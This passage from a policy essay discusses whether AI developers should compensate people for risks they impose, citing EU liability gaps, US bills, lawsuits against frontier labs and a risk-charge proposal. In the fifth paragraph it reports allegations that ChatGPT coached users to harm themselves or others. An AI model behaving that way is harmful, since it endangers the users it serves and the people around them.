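Someone in Paris may therefore have a good claim if a defective model injures them, but has none if it only endangers them. It is also unclear who should pay when a system causes harm during testing, before it is on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses this problem and the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate directive on AI liability. In October, European lawmakers disagreed about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

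American bills differ on how far AI developers should be liable for harm. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would make developers liable for some injuries to bystanders without proof that the developer was careless. All three bills concern harm that has already happened, so none would require developers to compensate people just for being put at risk.

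The lawsuits are mainly about stopping or punishing the companies. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, but aren't asking for damages for the people at risk.

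In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models that OpenAI can't show to be aligned with human values. Florida, which had sued in June, asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. If the pause makes people safer, it may be worth more to them than a small payment, but it doesn't compensate them for the risk they have already borne.

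### Whether payment becomes a licence to endanger people

If companies can pay for endangering people, they may treat the payment as the price of doing so. Weil says strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. So a developer that expected to make $2 billion from a model would go ahead despite a $1 billion charge for its 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. An economist may consider that the right result, but people who think they have a claim against being put in danger will object that they were never asked whether they would give up that claim for money.

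Letting companies pay to impose catastrophic risks is more worrying when the price is too low. Few companies would pay $80 billion to impose a one in a million chance of killing everyone, so a full charge would stop most dangerous projects. A capped or token payment might make a company look as if it had settled its debt when it had paid only a tiny part. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act similarly complain that its liability cap subsidizes nuclear power.

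Public ownership adds a conflict of interest. A government that owned half of the AI companies would lose money whenever it stopped them from releasing a dangerous model, and citizens who depended on the dividends might vote against blocking a release. A charge on risk is better in this respect because the payments fall as the companies become safer, although a government that relied on the revenue could still be tempted to let the danger continue.

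The best safeguard is to decide whether a company may take a risk before working out what it owes. A reactor's owner, for example, needs a licence as well as insurance. An AI regulator could forbid a training run that was too dangerous, however much the developer offered, and charge only for the risk in the runs it allowed. The San Francisco plaintiffs could then get the veto they want over unacceptable risks, and the public could still be paid for the risks that were allowed. Accepting the money shouldn't count as consent, so people who took it would keep their right to object, and to sue if they were later injured.

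Refusing compensation for fear of encouraging the companies would leave people with the same danger and no money. Lomasky's thrill-seeker, who had paid generously for breaking into forty-three cabins, plainly treated payment as a licence. Somebody should have stopped him from going out in blizzards, but that doesn't mean the owners should return his money.
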